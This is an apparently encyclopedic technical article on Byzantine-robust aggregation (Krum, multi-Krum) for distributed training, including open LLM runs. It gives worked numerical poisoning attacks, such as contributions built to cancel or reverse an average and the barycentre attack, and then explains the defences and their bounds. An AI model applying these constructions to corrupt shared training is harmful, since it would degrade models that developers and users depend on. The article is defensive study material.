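# Byzantine-robust aggregation: Krum, multi-Krum and related defences against poisoned contributions

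## The setting: combining contributions when some may be hostile

Byzantine-robust aggregation is a family of methods for combining numerical inputs from many participants when some may be faulty or hostile. A "Byzantine" participant is one that may behave in any way. The methods are used mostly in distributed machine learning, in which many computers train one model together. Each participant sends in a vector (a list of numbers). The honest vectors differ a little from one another, and nobody knows in advance who is honest. The methods aim to produce a single vector close to what the honest participants would have produced on their own. Krum, a method from 2017, chooses the vector closest to its nearest neighbours.

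### A round of training

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to lower a loss, which measures how wrong the output is. The gradient of the loss is the vector of its slopes, one for each parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss. Computing the gradient over all the data at every step would take too long, so each step usually uses an estimate from a random sample.

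Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, set out the distributed version in rounds. A central machine, the parameter server, sends the current parameters xₜ to n workers. Each honest worker draws a sample of data, computes a gradient estimate Vᵢ from it and returns the estimate. The server applies a function F to the n vectors it has received and takes a step of size γₜ:

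xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γₜ · F(V₁, …, Vₙ)

If a worker sends nothing in a round, the server uses a zero vector in its place. Under this model, the server is reliable and the honest workers' vectors are independent draws whose expected value is the true gradient.

Each Vᵢ is a contribution, meaning whatever one participant submits in a round. The parameters are the shared state that everyone reads and the contributions rebuild. F is the aggregation rule, n is the number of contributions, and f is the maximum number of Byzantine contributions assumed by the rule.

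*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 72 billion parameters, trained in similar rounds over the internet by participants who needed no prior approval. Each participant takes 30 training steps on its own hardware and submits a compressed "pseudo-gradient", the difference between its starting and ending parameters. There is no parameter server, so every participant downloads the selected pseudo-gradients, averages them and takes the same step, which keeps their models identical. Before averaging, a validator scores the submissions, mainly by whether they lower the model's error on small batches of data, and selects which to include. The system also scales each submission relative to the median length so that none can dominate the average by size alone. This scaling limits how far a bad submission can move the average, but not in which direction.

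*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes another open run, in which 330 contributor nodes trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model over 40 days. The run's safeguard is an admission service that verifies each machine's software package before it joins.

### The word "Byzantine" and what it lets an attacker do

The term "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes divisions of an army camped around an enemy city. Their generals must agree on a plan, communicating only by messenger, and some of them may be traitors. Lamport later recalled that he first made the generals Albanian, thinking Albania was too closed a society for anyone to object. He moved the story to Byzantium after a colleague pointed out that there were Albanians elsewhere.

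The generals stood for components of a computer system. Engineers had often assumed that a broken component simply stops. A Byzantine component may instead keep running and send anything, including the message that does most damage. *Machine Learning with Adversaries*, the published version of Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues' 2017 work, lists software bugs, network delays and biased local data as possible causes of such behaviour, alongside deliberate attack.

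Blanchard and colleagues analyse a worst case in which the Byzantine workers know the aggregation rule and the vectors that the honest workers are submitting in the same round, and can coordinate their own submissions. The Byzantine workers cannot alter an honest worker's vector, corrupt the server or exceed f in number.

The assumption that an attacker knows the honest vectors is more realistic in an open system than it may seem. Participants in the Covenant-72B run upload their vectors to storage that the other participants can find and read, so a late submitter could in principle look at the rest before composing its own. In any case, a guarantee against an attacker with full knowledge also holds against attackers who know less.

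### Why averaging fails

Against such an attacker the ordinary average has no defence at all, and neither does any weighted average with fixed weights. The proof by Blanchard and colleagues takes a few lines. Suppose the rule is

F = λ₁V₁ + λ₂V₂ + … + λₙVₙ

where the weights λ are fixed and none of them is zero. Let U be any vector the attacker would like the server to adopt, and let the attacker be worker n. It submits

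Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ

Substituting this into the rule cancels the honest terms and leaves F = U, so a single attacker can set the output exactly. If it chooses the reverse of the true gradient every round, the model gets steadily worse.

Giving a suspect worker a small weight does not help, because the attacker can scale up its vector to compensate. A weight of zero would work, but the server would already have to know which workers to exclude. An attacker who cannot see the honest vectors cannot make the average exactly U, but can still move it arbitrarily far by sending a large enough vector.

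A small example shows how much damage hostile contributions can do to an average. The model has a single parameter, so each of the seven contributors submits one number. Five are honest and submit 0.8, 0.95, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, whose mean is 1.03. Two are hostile and both submit 10. The average of all seven is 3.59, more than three times the honest mean and well above every honest contribution, so the server steps in the right direction but much too far. The hostile pair could instead reverse the step by making the average −1. The seven numbers must then sum to −7, and the honest five sum to 5.15, so each attacker submits −6.075.

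The obvious fix is to replace the fixed weighted sum with another kind of rule, such as the median. The median of the seven numbers in the first attack is 1.1, which an honest worker submitted. But resisting attack is not enough. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) points out that a server that outputs zero whatever it receives is immune to attack and learns nothing. A useful rule has to stay near the honest average when attackers are present and lose little accuracy when they are not. This is fairly easy in one dimension, but with billions of parameters there is no single ordering from smallest to largest, so "the middle" can mean several different things.

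### False contributions and equivocation

The hostile pair above each sent one false contribution to one server. Equivocation is a different attack, in which a participant sends different contributions to different recipients under one identity in the same round. It cannot occur with a single trusted server, because there is only one recipient. It becomes a serious problem when participants exchange vectors directly and each computes the result for itself, because two honest participants can run the same flawless rule on different inputs and end the round with different models.

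Lamport and colleagues were concerned above all with equivocation. Suppose there are three generals, a commander and two lieutenants. The first lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, but the second lieutenant tells him that the commander ordered a retreat. Either the commander gave conflicting orders or the second lieutenant is lying, and the first lieutenant cannot tell which. They built on this case to show that, when messages carry no signatures, agreement is possible only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal. The same condition applies even if the generals need only agree approximately, for example on an attack time to within ten minutes. With unforgeable signatures, the problem can be solved for any number of traitors.

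The two-thirds condition also applies to optimisation and learning. Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021), in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*, note that a fully connected group of peers can simulate an algorithm designed for a trusted server as long as f < n/3. The peers use Byzantine broadcast, a protocol that makes all honest recipients settle on the same message from each sender. This gives the honest peers identical lists of vectors, but some of the vectors are false, so the peers still need an aggregation rule. ACFA (2026) applies multi-Krum to replicated state without a coordinator, so it has to handle both agreement and aggregation.

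### Why a vote does not settle the matter

A standard way to get reliable results from unreliable computers is to run the same computation on several machines and take a majority vote. As Lamport and colleagues state, this assumes that all the working machines produce the same output, which holds when they start from the same input. In distributed training, the point of having many workers is that each one processes different data, so their honest answers differ slightly and are all legitimate. In the seven-number example, no two honest workers agree and the only value with more than one vote is 10, so choosing the most common answer would select the attackers' value.

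Blanchard and colleagues consider two ways of getting the workers to agree on each update, both using state-machine replication, the classical technique in which every machine carries out the same sequence of changes. The workers could agree on a sample of data and each compute the update from it, but every machine would then repeat the same heavy work, which removes the reason for distributing it. They could instead agree on an update that one of them proposes, but they could not check that the proposer computed it honestly from real data.

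A compromise is to repeat only part of the work. *ByzShield* (2020) and related methods assign each gradient computation to more than one machine, so that a false result can be detected when it differs from the other copies. This gives stronger guarantees than robust aggregation but requires more computation. If any two machines in the pool may be hostile, each computation needs five copies to ensure an honest majority. Open networks have also moved away from exact checking. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) introduced the scoring system later used for Covenant-72B, which compares the contributions themselves and rewards the useful ones. The paper contrasts this approach with schemes that verify that a machine performed a prescribed computation.

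The same problem arises with contributions other than gradients. Liu and colleagues mention robots choosing the meeting point that minimises their total travel, and sensors that pool their observations to identify an object. Software agents also face it when several write to a common record that all of them later read, or when a program merges their separate answers to one question. The contribution is then an edit or an answer, and the shared state is the record or the merged reply. A vote is enough if the answer is a choice from a short list, since honest agents may well agree exactly. But two honest agents will seldom write the same paragraph of prose, so someone has to define when two answers are close before a rule like Krum is useful.

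### The limit at one half

Suppose six contributors each submit one number, and up to three of them may be hostile. Three send 0 and three send 1,000. The right answer is 0 if the first three are honest and 1,000 if the other three are. The aggregation rule receives the same six numbers in both cases and must return the same output, so it is badly wrong in at least one of them. Replacing 1,000 with a larger number increases the error without limit. No rule can avoid this, because the contributions don't contain the information needed to tell the two cases apart.

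Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) give the exact form of this limit in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. They measure a rule by its robustness coefficient κ*, which is the squared distance between the rule's output and the honest average, divided by the variance of the honest contributions, in the worst case. The worst case is taken over all possible inputs and all possible sets of n − f honest contributors. A rule counts as robust if κ* is finite, which requires a strict honest majority (n − 2f > 0). They also show that κ* is always at least f/(n − 2f).

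The second result means that even the best rule makes some error, as an example with seven contributors shows. Let five submit 0 and two submit 1, with f = 2. If the five are the honest ones, their variance is zero, so a robust rule has to output exactly 0. But the honest five might instead be the two who sent 1 and three of those who sent 0. Their average is 0.4 and their variance is 0.24. The output of 0 then has a squared error of 0.16, which is two-thirds of the variance and equals f/(n − 2f). With 100 contributors, the lower bound on this ratio is 0.125 when 10 may be hostile, 2 when 40 may be and 24.5 when 49 may be. The guarantee therefore becomes nearly worthless before the number of possibly hostile contributors reaches half the total, where it disappears.

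The limit of one half applies to rules that use only the contributions. A server with trustworthy data of its own can test each vector against that data, as the Covenant-72B validator does. The six-number argument then no longer applies, but the defence depends on the quality of the test. Rules without such data may fail in practice before attackers make up half of the workers. *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) reports an experiment with ten honest workers, each holding images of a different handwritten digit, and between one and nine attackers who reversed the sign of their gradients. Training broke down before the attackers made up a quarter of the workers.

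## Krum (2017): choosing the contribution nearest its neighbours

Honest gradients estimate the same quantity, so they lie fairly close together, while a vector that would do serious damage usually has to lie farther away. Krum uses only the contributions themselves, scoring each vector by its distance from its nearest neighbours, and the server adopts the vector with the lowest score. Blanchard and colleagues named the rule after a Bulgarian khan of the late eighth century who attacked the Byzantine empire. They present it as a combination of two simpler rules, one easy to defeat and the other too slow to run.

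### Two simpler rules that fail

The easily defeated rule selects the submitted vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. This sounds safe, but the rule is a disguised form of averaging. For any vector U,

Σ‖U − Vᵢ‖² = n‖U − V̄‖² + Σ‖Vᵢ − V̄‖²

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector and V̄ is the average, or barycentre, of all n vectors. The last term is the same for every U. The rule therefore always selects the submitted vector nearest to the average, and attackers can move the average wherever they like.

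Two attackers can exploit this by dividing the work. In the seven-number example, where the honest values run from 0.8 to 1.3, suppose one attacker submits 100 and the other submits 17.525, which is the average of the other six numbers and therefore of all seven. The sum of squared distances is about 8,163 for 17.525, whereas the lowest honest sum, for 1.3, is about 10,005, so the server selects 17.525, about seventeen times the honest mean. The value 100 will not be selected, but it moves the barycentre to the point that the second attacker submits. In a larger group, f − 1 attackers can move the barycentre while the remaining attacker submits it.

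A lone attacker cannot both pull the average away from the honest numbers and submit the number nearest to it. If one of seven numbers is hostile, the average is six times nearer to the mean of the six honest numbers than to the hostile one, so the rule selects an honest number unless the hostile one is close to them anyway. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that the rule tolerates only one Byzantine worker.

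Under the slow rule, the server looks for a majority that agrees by examining every subset of n − f vectors and finding the one with the smallest diameter, which is the distance between its two most distant members. A vector far from the rest cannot belong to a tight subset, however many other attackers try to help it. With seven contributors and f = 2, there are 21 subsets of five, and the tightest consists of the five honest vectors, with a diameter of 0.5. But the number of subsets grows exponentially when f is a fixed share of n, from 15,504 for 20 contributors with f = 5 to about 2.4 × 10²³ for 100 contributors with f = 25.

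The idea is still used for small groups. *Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning* (2019) uses it under the name Minimum-Diameter Averaging and claims that it tolerates noisier honest gradients than Krum.

### The algorithm

Krum keeps the distances of the first rule but ignores the remote vectors, as the second rule does. In each round, the server carries out four steps:

1. It computes the squared distance between every pair of vectors.
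2. For each vector Vᵢ, it finds the n − f − 2 other vectors closest to Vᵢ. These are the neighbours of Vᵢ.
3. It adds up the squared distances from Vᵢ to its neighbours. The sum is the score s(i).
4. It outputs the vector with the lowest score. If several vectors tie, it takes the one from the worker with the smallest identifier.

In the original seven-number attack, both hostile contributors submit 10. With n = 7 and f = 2, each contribution has three neighbours.

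| Contribution | Three nearest others | Squared distances | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.95, 1.0, 1.1 | 0.0225 + 0.04 + 0.09 | 0.1525 |
| 0.95 | 1.0, 0.8, 1.1 | 0.0025 + 0.0225 + 0.0225 | 0.0475 |
| 1.0 | 0.95, 1.1, 0.8 | 0.0025 + 0.01 + 0.04 | 0.0525 |
| 1.1 | 1.0, 0.95, 1.3 | 0.01 + 0.0225 + 0.04 | 0.0725 |
| 1.3 | 1.1, 1.0, 0.95 | 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.1225 | 0.2525 |
| 10 (each) | the other 10, 1.3, 1.1 | 0 + 75.69 + 79.21 | 154.9 |

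Krum outputs 0.95, which is 0.08 from the honest mean of 1.03. The plain average is off by 2.56. Each hostile 10 has one neighbour at distance zero, but its other two neighbours must be honest contributions, which are far away. The barycentre attack fails for the same reason. If the hostile pair submits 100 and 17.525, the honest contributions keep their scores from the table and 17.525 scores about 806.

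Krum can fail if each contribution has too few neighbours. Suppose the server had set f = 4 for the same seven contributors, so that each contribution had only one neighbour. The two 10s would then score zero, and Krum would output 10. To prevent this, any group of identical hostile vectors must be too small to fill its members' neighbour lists, which is one reason f cannot be close to half of n.

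Krum runs in O(n²(d + log n)) time, where n is the number of vectors and d is the number of parameters. For each vector, the server computes about n distances, each taking about d operations, and then sorts them. A later version of the analysis replaces the sorting with a faster way of finding the smallest distances, which reduces the expected time to O(n²d). The saving is small because d is far larger than log n in any modern model. More importantly, Krum's running time grows only in proportion to d. An earlier method for getting machines to agree approximately on a vector takes time of order nᵈ, so with seven machines every additional parameter multiplies the work by seven. Plain averaging is still much faster than Krum, at about nd operations.

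### What the guarantee promises

Krum does not identify the attackers, and it sometimes outputs a vector that an attacker submitted. Suppose both hostile contributors copy the highest honest value and submit 1.3. Each of the three contributions of 1.3 then has two neighbours at distance zero and a third whose value is 1.1, so it scores 0.04. This is lower than the score of 0.0475 for 0.95, so Krum outputs 1.3. The attackers have influenced the result, but only by submitting a value that an honest worker also submitted.

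A guarantee for Krum therefore has to concern the quality of the output and not its author. Blanchard and colleagues call the property they need (α, f)-Byzantine resilience. Let g be the true gradient, G an honest worker's random estimate of it, F the output of the rule and E the expected value. The angle α lies between 0 and 90 degrees, with 90 excluded. The rule is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient if it meets two requirements, whichever f workers are Byzantine and whatever they submit:

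- ⟨E F, g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α)·‖g‖² > 0
- For r = 2, 3 and 4, the expected value of ‖F‖ʳ is at most a linear combination of products of the corresponding moments of ‖G‖, such as its mean and mean square.

The inner product ⟨E F, g⟩ is positive when the two vectors point less than 90 degrees apart. The first requirement therefore means that the output points in broadly the right direction on average, so a small step against it lowers the loss, though individual rounds may still go wrong. The second requirement prevents rare but enormous outputs, which could ruin training even if the average direction were right.

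The angle has a simple geometric origin. If the expected output lies within a distance r of g, and r is shorter than g itself, then the first requirement holds with sin α = r/‖g‖. The theorem supplies such a distance for Krum. It assumes that n > 2f + 2, or equivalently n ≥ 2f + 3, and that

η(n, f)·√d·σ < ‖g‖

Here √d·σ is the root-mean-square distance of an honest gradient from the true one, which means noise of σ per parameter if the noise is spread evenly. The factor η depends only on n and f. Under these two conditions, Krum is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient, with sin α equal to the left-hand side divided by ‖g‖.

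Krum's theorem requires n ≥ 2f + 3, which is slightly stricter than the honest majority that any robust rule needs. It covers at most 8 attackers among 20 workers and 48 among 100, whereas the absolute limits are 9 and 49. *Brief Announcement*, a short version of the work, therefore describes the tolerated share as one half only "asymptotically". Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues did not know whether this condition was the best possible for Krum.

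### Why a hostile vector cannot win from far away

The proof compares the selected vector with the average of its honest neighbours. This is straightforward if the selected vector is honest. The expected squared distance between two independent honest gradients is 2dσ², so an honest vector can't be far from its honest neighbours.

The hard case is when Krum selects a Byzantine vector, since the attacker may have composed it after seeing all the honest ones. Krum selects the vector with the lowest score, so the Byzantine vector's score is at most the score s(i) of any honest vector Vᵢ. The squared distances from the Byzantine vector to the honest vectors among its neighbours therefore sum to at most s(i).

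This is useful largely because attackers can't inflate s(i) far, even though it also includes the distances from Vᵢ to any Byzantine neighbours. The "−2" in the number of neighbours limits them. Of the n − 1 vectors other than Vᵢ, n − f − 2 are neighbours and f + 1 are not. At most f of those f + 1 can be Byzantine, so at least one honest vector lies outside the neighbour list, at least as far from Vᵢ as every neighbour. In the table, the contributions left out for 0.95 are 1.3 and the two 10s. A hostile number could replace one of the three neighbours of 0.95 only if it were at least as close to 0.95 as an honest number that drops off the list.

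Every distance in the upper bound is now at most a distance between two honest vectors, which the noise in the honest vectors limits. The proof also needs each vector to have at least one honest neighbour. Up to f of a vector's n − f − 2 neighbours can be attackers, which leaves at least n − 2f − 2 honest ones. This number is at least one when n ≥ 2f + 3.

Blanchard and colleagues compare the argument to the median, which always lies between two honest values when honest values are in the majority. Krum extends this protection to many dimensions, but the resulting bound is large because the proof adds together the bounds for every vector Krum might select.

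### The condition on honest noise

The size of that sum appears in η, which Blanchard and colleagues give as

η(n, f) = √( 2·( n − f + [ f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1) ] / (n − 2f − 2) ) )

For n = 20 and f = 5, the fraction is 415/8, or about 51.9, and η is about 11.6, so the noise of an honest gradient must be less than about a twelfth of the true gradient's length. The requirement gets harder to meet as f rises, because the denominator n − 2f − 2 shrinks.

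| f, with n = 20 | η(n, f) | Largest permitted noise, as a share of the gradient's length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 | 15% |
| 3 | 8.1 | 12% |
| 5 | 11.6 | 8.6% |
| 7 | 18.9 | 5.3% |
| 8 | 28.4 | 3.5% |

The theorem guarantees nothing without this second condition, which is easy to forget when quoting Krum's guarantee as "any minority of attackers, almost up to half". The worked example does not meet the condition, so the theorem did not guarantee the good answer Krum gave there. With n = 7 and f = 2, η is about 7.3. The five honest numbers lie a root-mean-square distance of 0.166 from their mean. Multiplying this distance by η gives about 1.22, which exceeds the gradient's length of 1.03 if we take the honest mean as the true gradient.

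Each worker normally averages the gradient over a mini-batch, a small random sample of training examples, and can reduce the noise by using a larger one. The noise falls with the square root of the sample size. If a gradient computed from one example has noise as large as the gradient itself, then with n = 20 and f = 5 each worker needs at least 134 examples per round. As training approaches a minimum of the loss, the gradient shrinks towards zero but the noise usually does not. Once the gradient is a tenth of its earlier length, each worker needs more than 13,000 examples, assuming the noise per example has stayed the same.

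This limits what Krum can guarantee about the end of training. Blanchard and colleagues prove that the gradient converges to zero if the noise condition holds at every point, along with standard assumptions about the smoothness of the loss and the gradual reduction of the step size. They also assume that, far from the origin, the loss slopes upwards clearly enough to keep the parameters from drifting away. They interpret the result more modestly, saying that the parameters reach an "almost flat" region where the gradient is no longer than η·√d·σ. Such a region need not surround a good minimum, and it may be wide if η is large or the gradients are noisy. Inside it, attackers can disguise their contributions as honest noise and bias the selection, and later attacks do this in practice.

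*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) stresses that the noise condition, which came from the laboratory that produced Krum, is sufficient but not necessary. A rule may therefore work where the condition fails, as Krum did in the worked example. The underlying property is hard to check directly because it has to hold for every possible hostile submission, and at the time the noise condition was the only checkable test for it.

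Guerraoui and colleagues also show that the test can become useless in differentially private training, where honest workers add random noise to their gradients so that nobody can infer much about any single training example. This noise stays the same size as the true gradient approaches zero, so no aggregation rule satisfies the condition at every point, whatever its η. The researchers therefore require the condition only where the gradient is longer than some threshold, which gives approximate convergence down to about that threshold. In a note on the paper, they call (α, f)-resilience a restrictive model and refer readers to an analysis based on a more general definition.

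### The other assumptions

The theorem requires honest gradients to be independent draws from one distribution, which Blanchard and colleagues suggest achieving by drawing every worker's data uniformly from the same source. The proof uses this assumption whenever it replaces the expected squared distance between two honest gradients with 2dσ². If workers hold different kinds of data, an honest gradient may lie far from all the others, and the theorem doesn't apply.

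The server must also be reliable and work in synchronous rounds, waiting for all the vectors before it computes the scores. Blanchard and colleagues note that several machines could replace the single server by using state-machine replication. They leave open how to handle Byzantine workers when communication is asynchronous, which makes it hard to tell a slow honest worker from a hostile one that sends nothing.

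The server needs to know f, or at least a safe upper limit, in advance because f sets the length of the neighbour lists. An estimate that is too low leaves more attackers than the theorem covers, while one that is too high shortens the lists and, in the extreme case, lets a small hostile group fill them, as happened above with f = 4. In the patent application *Byzantine Tolerant Gradient Descent For Distributed Machine Learning With Adversaries*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2020) suggest changing the number of neighbours when an operator suspects some machines more strongly than others, for example because they lack a critical security update. However, the proof covers only the standard n − f − 2 neighbours.

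### The 2017 experiments

The first version of the Krum paper was purely theoretical. Blanchard and colleagues added experiments for the NeurIPS conference later in 2017, and the patent application also describes them. They trained a multilayer perceptron with two hidden layers, which is a simple general-purpose neural network, and a small convolutional network, which is suited to images. The tasks were filtering spam on the spambase dataset and recognising handwritten digits on MNIST. They plotted the error rates as curves and compared them in words.

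The main spam test used 20 workers, and each honest worker used a mini-batch of only three examples. A third were hostile and submitted random vectors from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 200 in every coordinate. Averaging did not converge, while Krum performed as it did without attackers. This confirms the theory in an easy case, since vectors that large lie far from the honest ones and from each other.

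With no attackers, averaging learned faster than Krum because averaging 20 independent gradients cancels much of their noise, while Krum uses only one of them. *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning* (2019) puts Krum's worst case at 1/n of the speed of averaging, so with 20 workers Krum could need up to 20 times as many steps. The paper allows some loss of speed in exchange for robustness but sets the target at (n − f)/n, the speed of a rule that uses n − f gradients, where n − f is the number of workers sure to be honest. For n = 20 and f = 5, the target is three-quarters of the speed of averaging.

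This drawback bothered the conference reviewers. One reviewer of the paper by Blanchard and colleagues argued that Krum would be worth using only where someone was certain that about a third of the machines would misbehave, and voted against acceptance. The objection is reasonable for a company that trains on its own well-maintained machines, but elsewhere the risk is higher than the reviewer suggested, because a single hostile worker can control an average.

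Blanchard and colleagues then tested whether larger mini-batches could recover the lost accuracy under a more purposeful attack. Each hostile worker computed an accurate gradient from the whole dataset, reversed it and scaled it up to a large length. These attackers, which the paper calls omniscient, made up 45% of the workers. After 500 rounds, Krum under this attack was as accurate as averaging with no attackers, if each worker used a mini-batch of about 20 examples. This result held for the multilayer perceptron on both tasks, and results were similar for the convolutional network on MNIST. Averaging still had the lowest error without attackers, but it failed when any were present.

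The 45% figure is impressive, but Krum could cope because the hostile vectors were so long. Among 20 workers, the number in the spam test, 45% would mean nine attackers, one more than the theorem allows. With n = 20 and f = 9, each vector's score covers its nine nearest neighbours. Even if all nine attackers sent an identical vector, each copy would have only eight others like it, so its score would include at least one huge distance to an honest vector. The attackers had excellent information about the gradient but used it to send vectors that were easy to tell from honest ones. Neither of the two attacks used hostile vectors that stay close to the honest ones, which is the risk implied by the noise condition.

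The reviewers also questioned the scale of the experiments. Spambase has 4,601 examples and MNIST 60,000, so one ordinary computer can train on either. One reviewer pointed out that 500 rounds with mini-batches of 100 amount to 50,000 examples, less than one pass through MNIST, and asked for results nearer to convergence. The theory is also weakest near convergence, because the gradient is smallest there relative to the noise.

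A last set of curves compared Krum with three variants on the spam task, again with mini-batches of three:

- The medoid is the submitted vector with the smallest sum of ordinary, unsquared distances to all the others.
- A mixed rule, "1−p Krum", uses the plain average with probability 1/t in round t and Krum otherwise. This comes to about seven averaging rounds in the first 500, most of them early.
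- Multi-Krum computes the same scores as Krum but averages the m vectors with the lowest scores. The test used m = n − f.

Without attackers, averaging and multi-Krum were the fastest, followed by the mixed rule, then Krum and the medoid. When a third of the workers sent random vectors, averaging made no progress, and Krum, the medoid and the mixed rule were about equally robust. The medoid depends on every vector, however remote, so the fact that it did as well as Krum shows that this test was undemanding. The attackers did not try to collude.

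Multi-Krum did best under attack, and learned about as efficiently as averaging did with no attackers. These curves made a strong practical case for it, but the theory came later, when the technical report *Supplementary proofs* set out to prove its resilience and measure its slowdown. As one reviewer noted, setting m = n − f favoured the method because it assumed that the server knew the number of attackers. Blanchard and colleagues described m as a way to trade speed against resilience, but they tested only this setting.

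## Multi-Krum: averaging several accepted contributions

In exchange for robustness, Krum uses only one of the n gradients in each round and discards the rest. When the model has many parameters, choosing the best-placed gradient makes up little of this loss, because the noise in an honest gradient spreads over so many coordinates that all the honest gradients lie at about the same distance from the true gradient and none is near the middle. The average of 81 honest gradients is typically nine times closer to the true gradient than any one of them. Multi-Krum recovers most of this benefit by averaging the m contributions with the lowest Krum scores.

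### How many contributions to keep

Multi-Krum is the same as Krum when m = 1 and takes the plain average of all contributions when m = n. The table shows the results for values of m in between, using the seven-number example, where the honest mean is 1.03. In one column both attackers send 10, and in the other both copy the highest honest value.

| m | Output when both attackers send 10 | Output when both send 1.3 |
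|---|---|---|
| 1 (Krum) | 0.95 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 1.017 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.03 | 1.17 |
| 6 | 2.525 | 1.158 |
| 7 (plain average) | 3.593 | 1.107 |

When the attackers send 10s, multi-Krum with m = 3 keeps 0.95, 1.0 and 1.1. Their average of 1.017 is 0.013 from the honest mean, while Krum is off by 0.08. With m = 5 the server keeps exactly the five honest numbers. With m = 6 it must also keep a 10, which ruins the average. So m must not exceed n − f. Above that limit, the average always includes at least one attacker's vector, which can be arbitrarily long.

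When both attackers send 1.3, the three copies of that number have the lowest scores, so a small m returns 1.3. A larger m averages them with other honest numbers, and the plain average does best. A small m therefore doesn't protect against attackers who stay close to the honest contributions. Both columns support a large m that still excludes f vectors, which suggests m = n − f, the setting used in the 2017 experiments. However, this requires a good estimate of f. A server that expected only one attacker among the seven would set m = 6 and include a 10 in the average.

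### The robustness coefficient

Comparing outputs for particular attacks says little about the attacks nobody has tried. Bareilles and colleagues therefore use the worst-case coefficient κ* introduced earlier. To write it as a formula, let S be a set of n − f contributions taken to be the honest ones, x̄_S their average and var(S) their variance, which is their mean squared distance from x̄_S. For an aggregation rule F,

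κ*(F) = sup ‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² / var(S)

Here "sup" means the least upper bound over all lists of n vectors and all choices of S. The definition excludes the case where the numerator and denominator are both zero.

In the original attack the honest variance is 0.0276, so the ratio is about 0.23 for Krum's output and 0.006 for multi-Krum's with m = 3. But the server would have received the same seven numbers if the honest values had been 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and both 10s. The honest mean would then be 4.68, the variance 18.9 and the ratio for multi-Krum's output 0.71, so κ* is at least 0.71 for multi-Krum with these settings.

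The definition involves no probabilities, so the analysis doesn't need to assume, as Krum's original theorem does, that the honest vectors are independent and come from the same kind of data. Instead, var(S) reflects differences in the data, and a rule with a modest κ* can still make a large error if the honest contributions are far apart. An existing convergence theorem shows that the loss of quality in the final model grows at most linearly with κ*.

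### Why selected contributions stay near the honest average

The proof of the upper bound combines two lemmas about the scores. For any point x, let N(x) be the n − f contributions nearest to x, including x itself if it is a contribution. The score is the mean squared distance to them:

s(x) = (1/(n − f)) · Σ ‖x − xⱼ‖², summed over j in N(x)

The first lemma is that the average score of the m selected contributions is at most 2·var(S). The average of the m lowest scores is no higher than the average of the n − f honest scores, because m ≤ n − f. Each honest score is no larger than that contribution's mean squared distance to the honest set, since N(x) contains the nearest n − f points and S has the same size. The mean squared distance between two randomly chosen members of a set is twice the set's variance.

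The second lemma turns a low score into closeness to the honest average. For any x and any α > 0,

‖x − x̄_S‖² ≤ [(n − f)/(n − 2f)] · [(1 + α)·s(x) + (1 + 1/α)·var(S)]

N(x) and S each contain n − f of the n contributions, so they have at least n − 2f in common. These shared contributions are close to x if x has a low score, and close to x̄_S on average because they are honest, which limits how far x can be from x̄_S. The fraction in front accounts for the overlap being only partial. It is 1.125 for n = 100 and f = 10, but 3 for f = 40.

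Now average the second lemma over the selected contributions and use the first lemma to replace their average score. The squared error is then at most var(S) times (n − f)/(n − 2f) times 3 + 2α + 1/α. The last expression is smallest at α = 1/√2, where it equals (1 + √2)², or about 5.83. So for every m up to n − f,

κ* ≤ (1 + √2)² · (n − f)/(n − 2f)

This bound is the same for multi-Krum as for Krum. To show a benefit from averaging, Bareilles and colleagues treat the honest and Byzantine members of the selection separately. At most f of the m selected vectors are Byzantine, so their share of the average is at most f/m, which falls as m rises. A handful of selected honest vectors might all be outliers, but a selection that includes most of the honest vectors can't consist only of outliers. The resulting second bound is

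κ* ≤ [(n − f)/(n − 2f)] · ( √(n − 2f)/√m + √(2f)/√m + f/m )²

The smaller of the two bounds applies. With n = 100 and f = 10, the first is smaller up to m = 38 and gives 6.56. Beyond that, the second is smaller, falling to 4.95 at m = 50, 3.43 at m = 70 and 2.62 at m = 90. If attackers are a tiny fraction of the contributors, the second bound becomes smaller when m is about 17% of n.

### What the bounds settle

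An upper bound may be far above the true κ*, so Bareilles and colleagues also look for inputs on which each rule performs badly. For Krum with n = 100 and f = 10, they place 49 contributions at 1 and 51 at 0. Krum outputs 0 because the larger cluster has slightly lower scores. If ten of the zeros are hostile, the honest mean is 0.544 and the squared error is 1.20 times the honest variance. Krum's κ* therefore lies between 1.20 and 6.56. The table gives the ranges for 100 contributors, with m = n − f for multi-Krum and f/(n − 2f) as the minimum for any rule.

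| f | Minimum for any rule | Krum | Multi-Krum, m = n − f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.125 | 1.20 to 6.56 | 0.50 to 2.62 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 1.58 to 7.77 | 1.33 to 4.43 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 2.33 to 10.20 | 3.00 to 7.79 |
| 40 | 2.00 | 4.45 to 17.49 | 2.00 to 17.26 |

For f = 10, multi-Krum has a much better guarantee than Krum. Its κ* is at most 2.62, while the best available upper bound for Krum is 6.56. The analysis proves that Krum's κ* is more than nine times the theoretical minimum, but not that it is larger than multi-Krum's, because the ranges of possible values overlap between 1.20 and 2.62.

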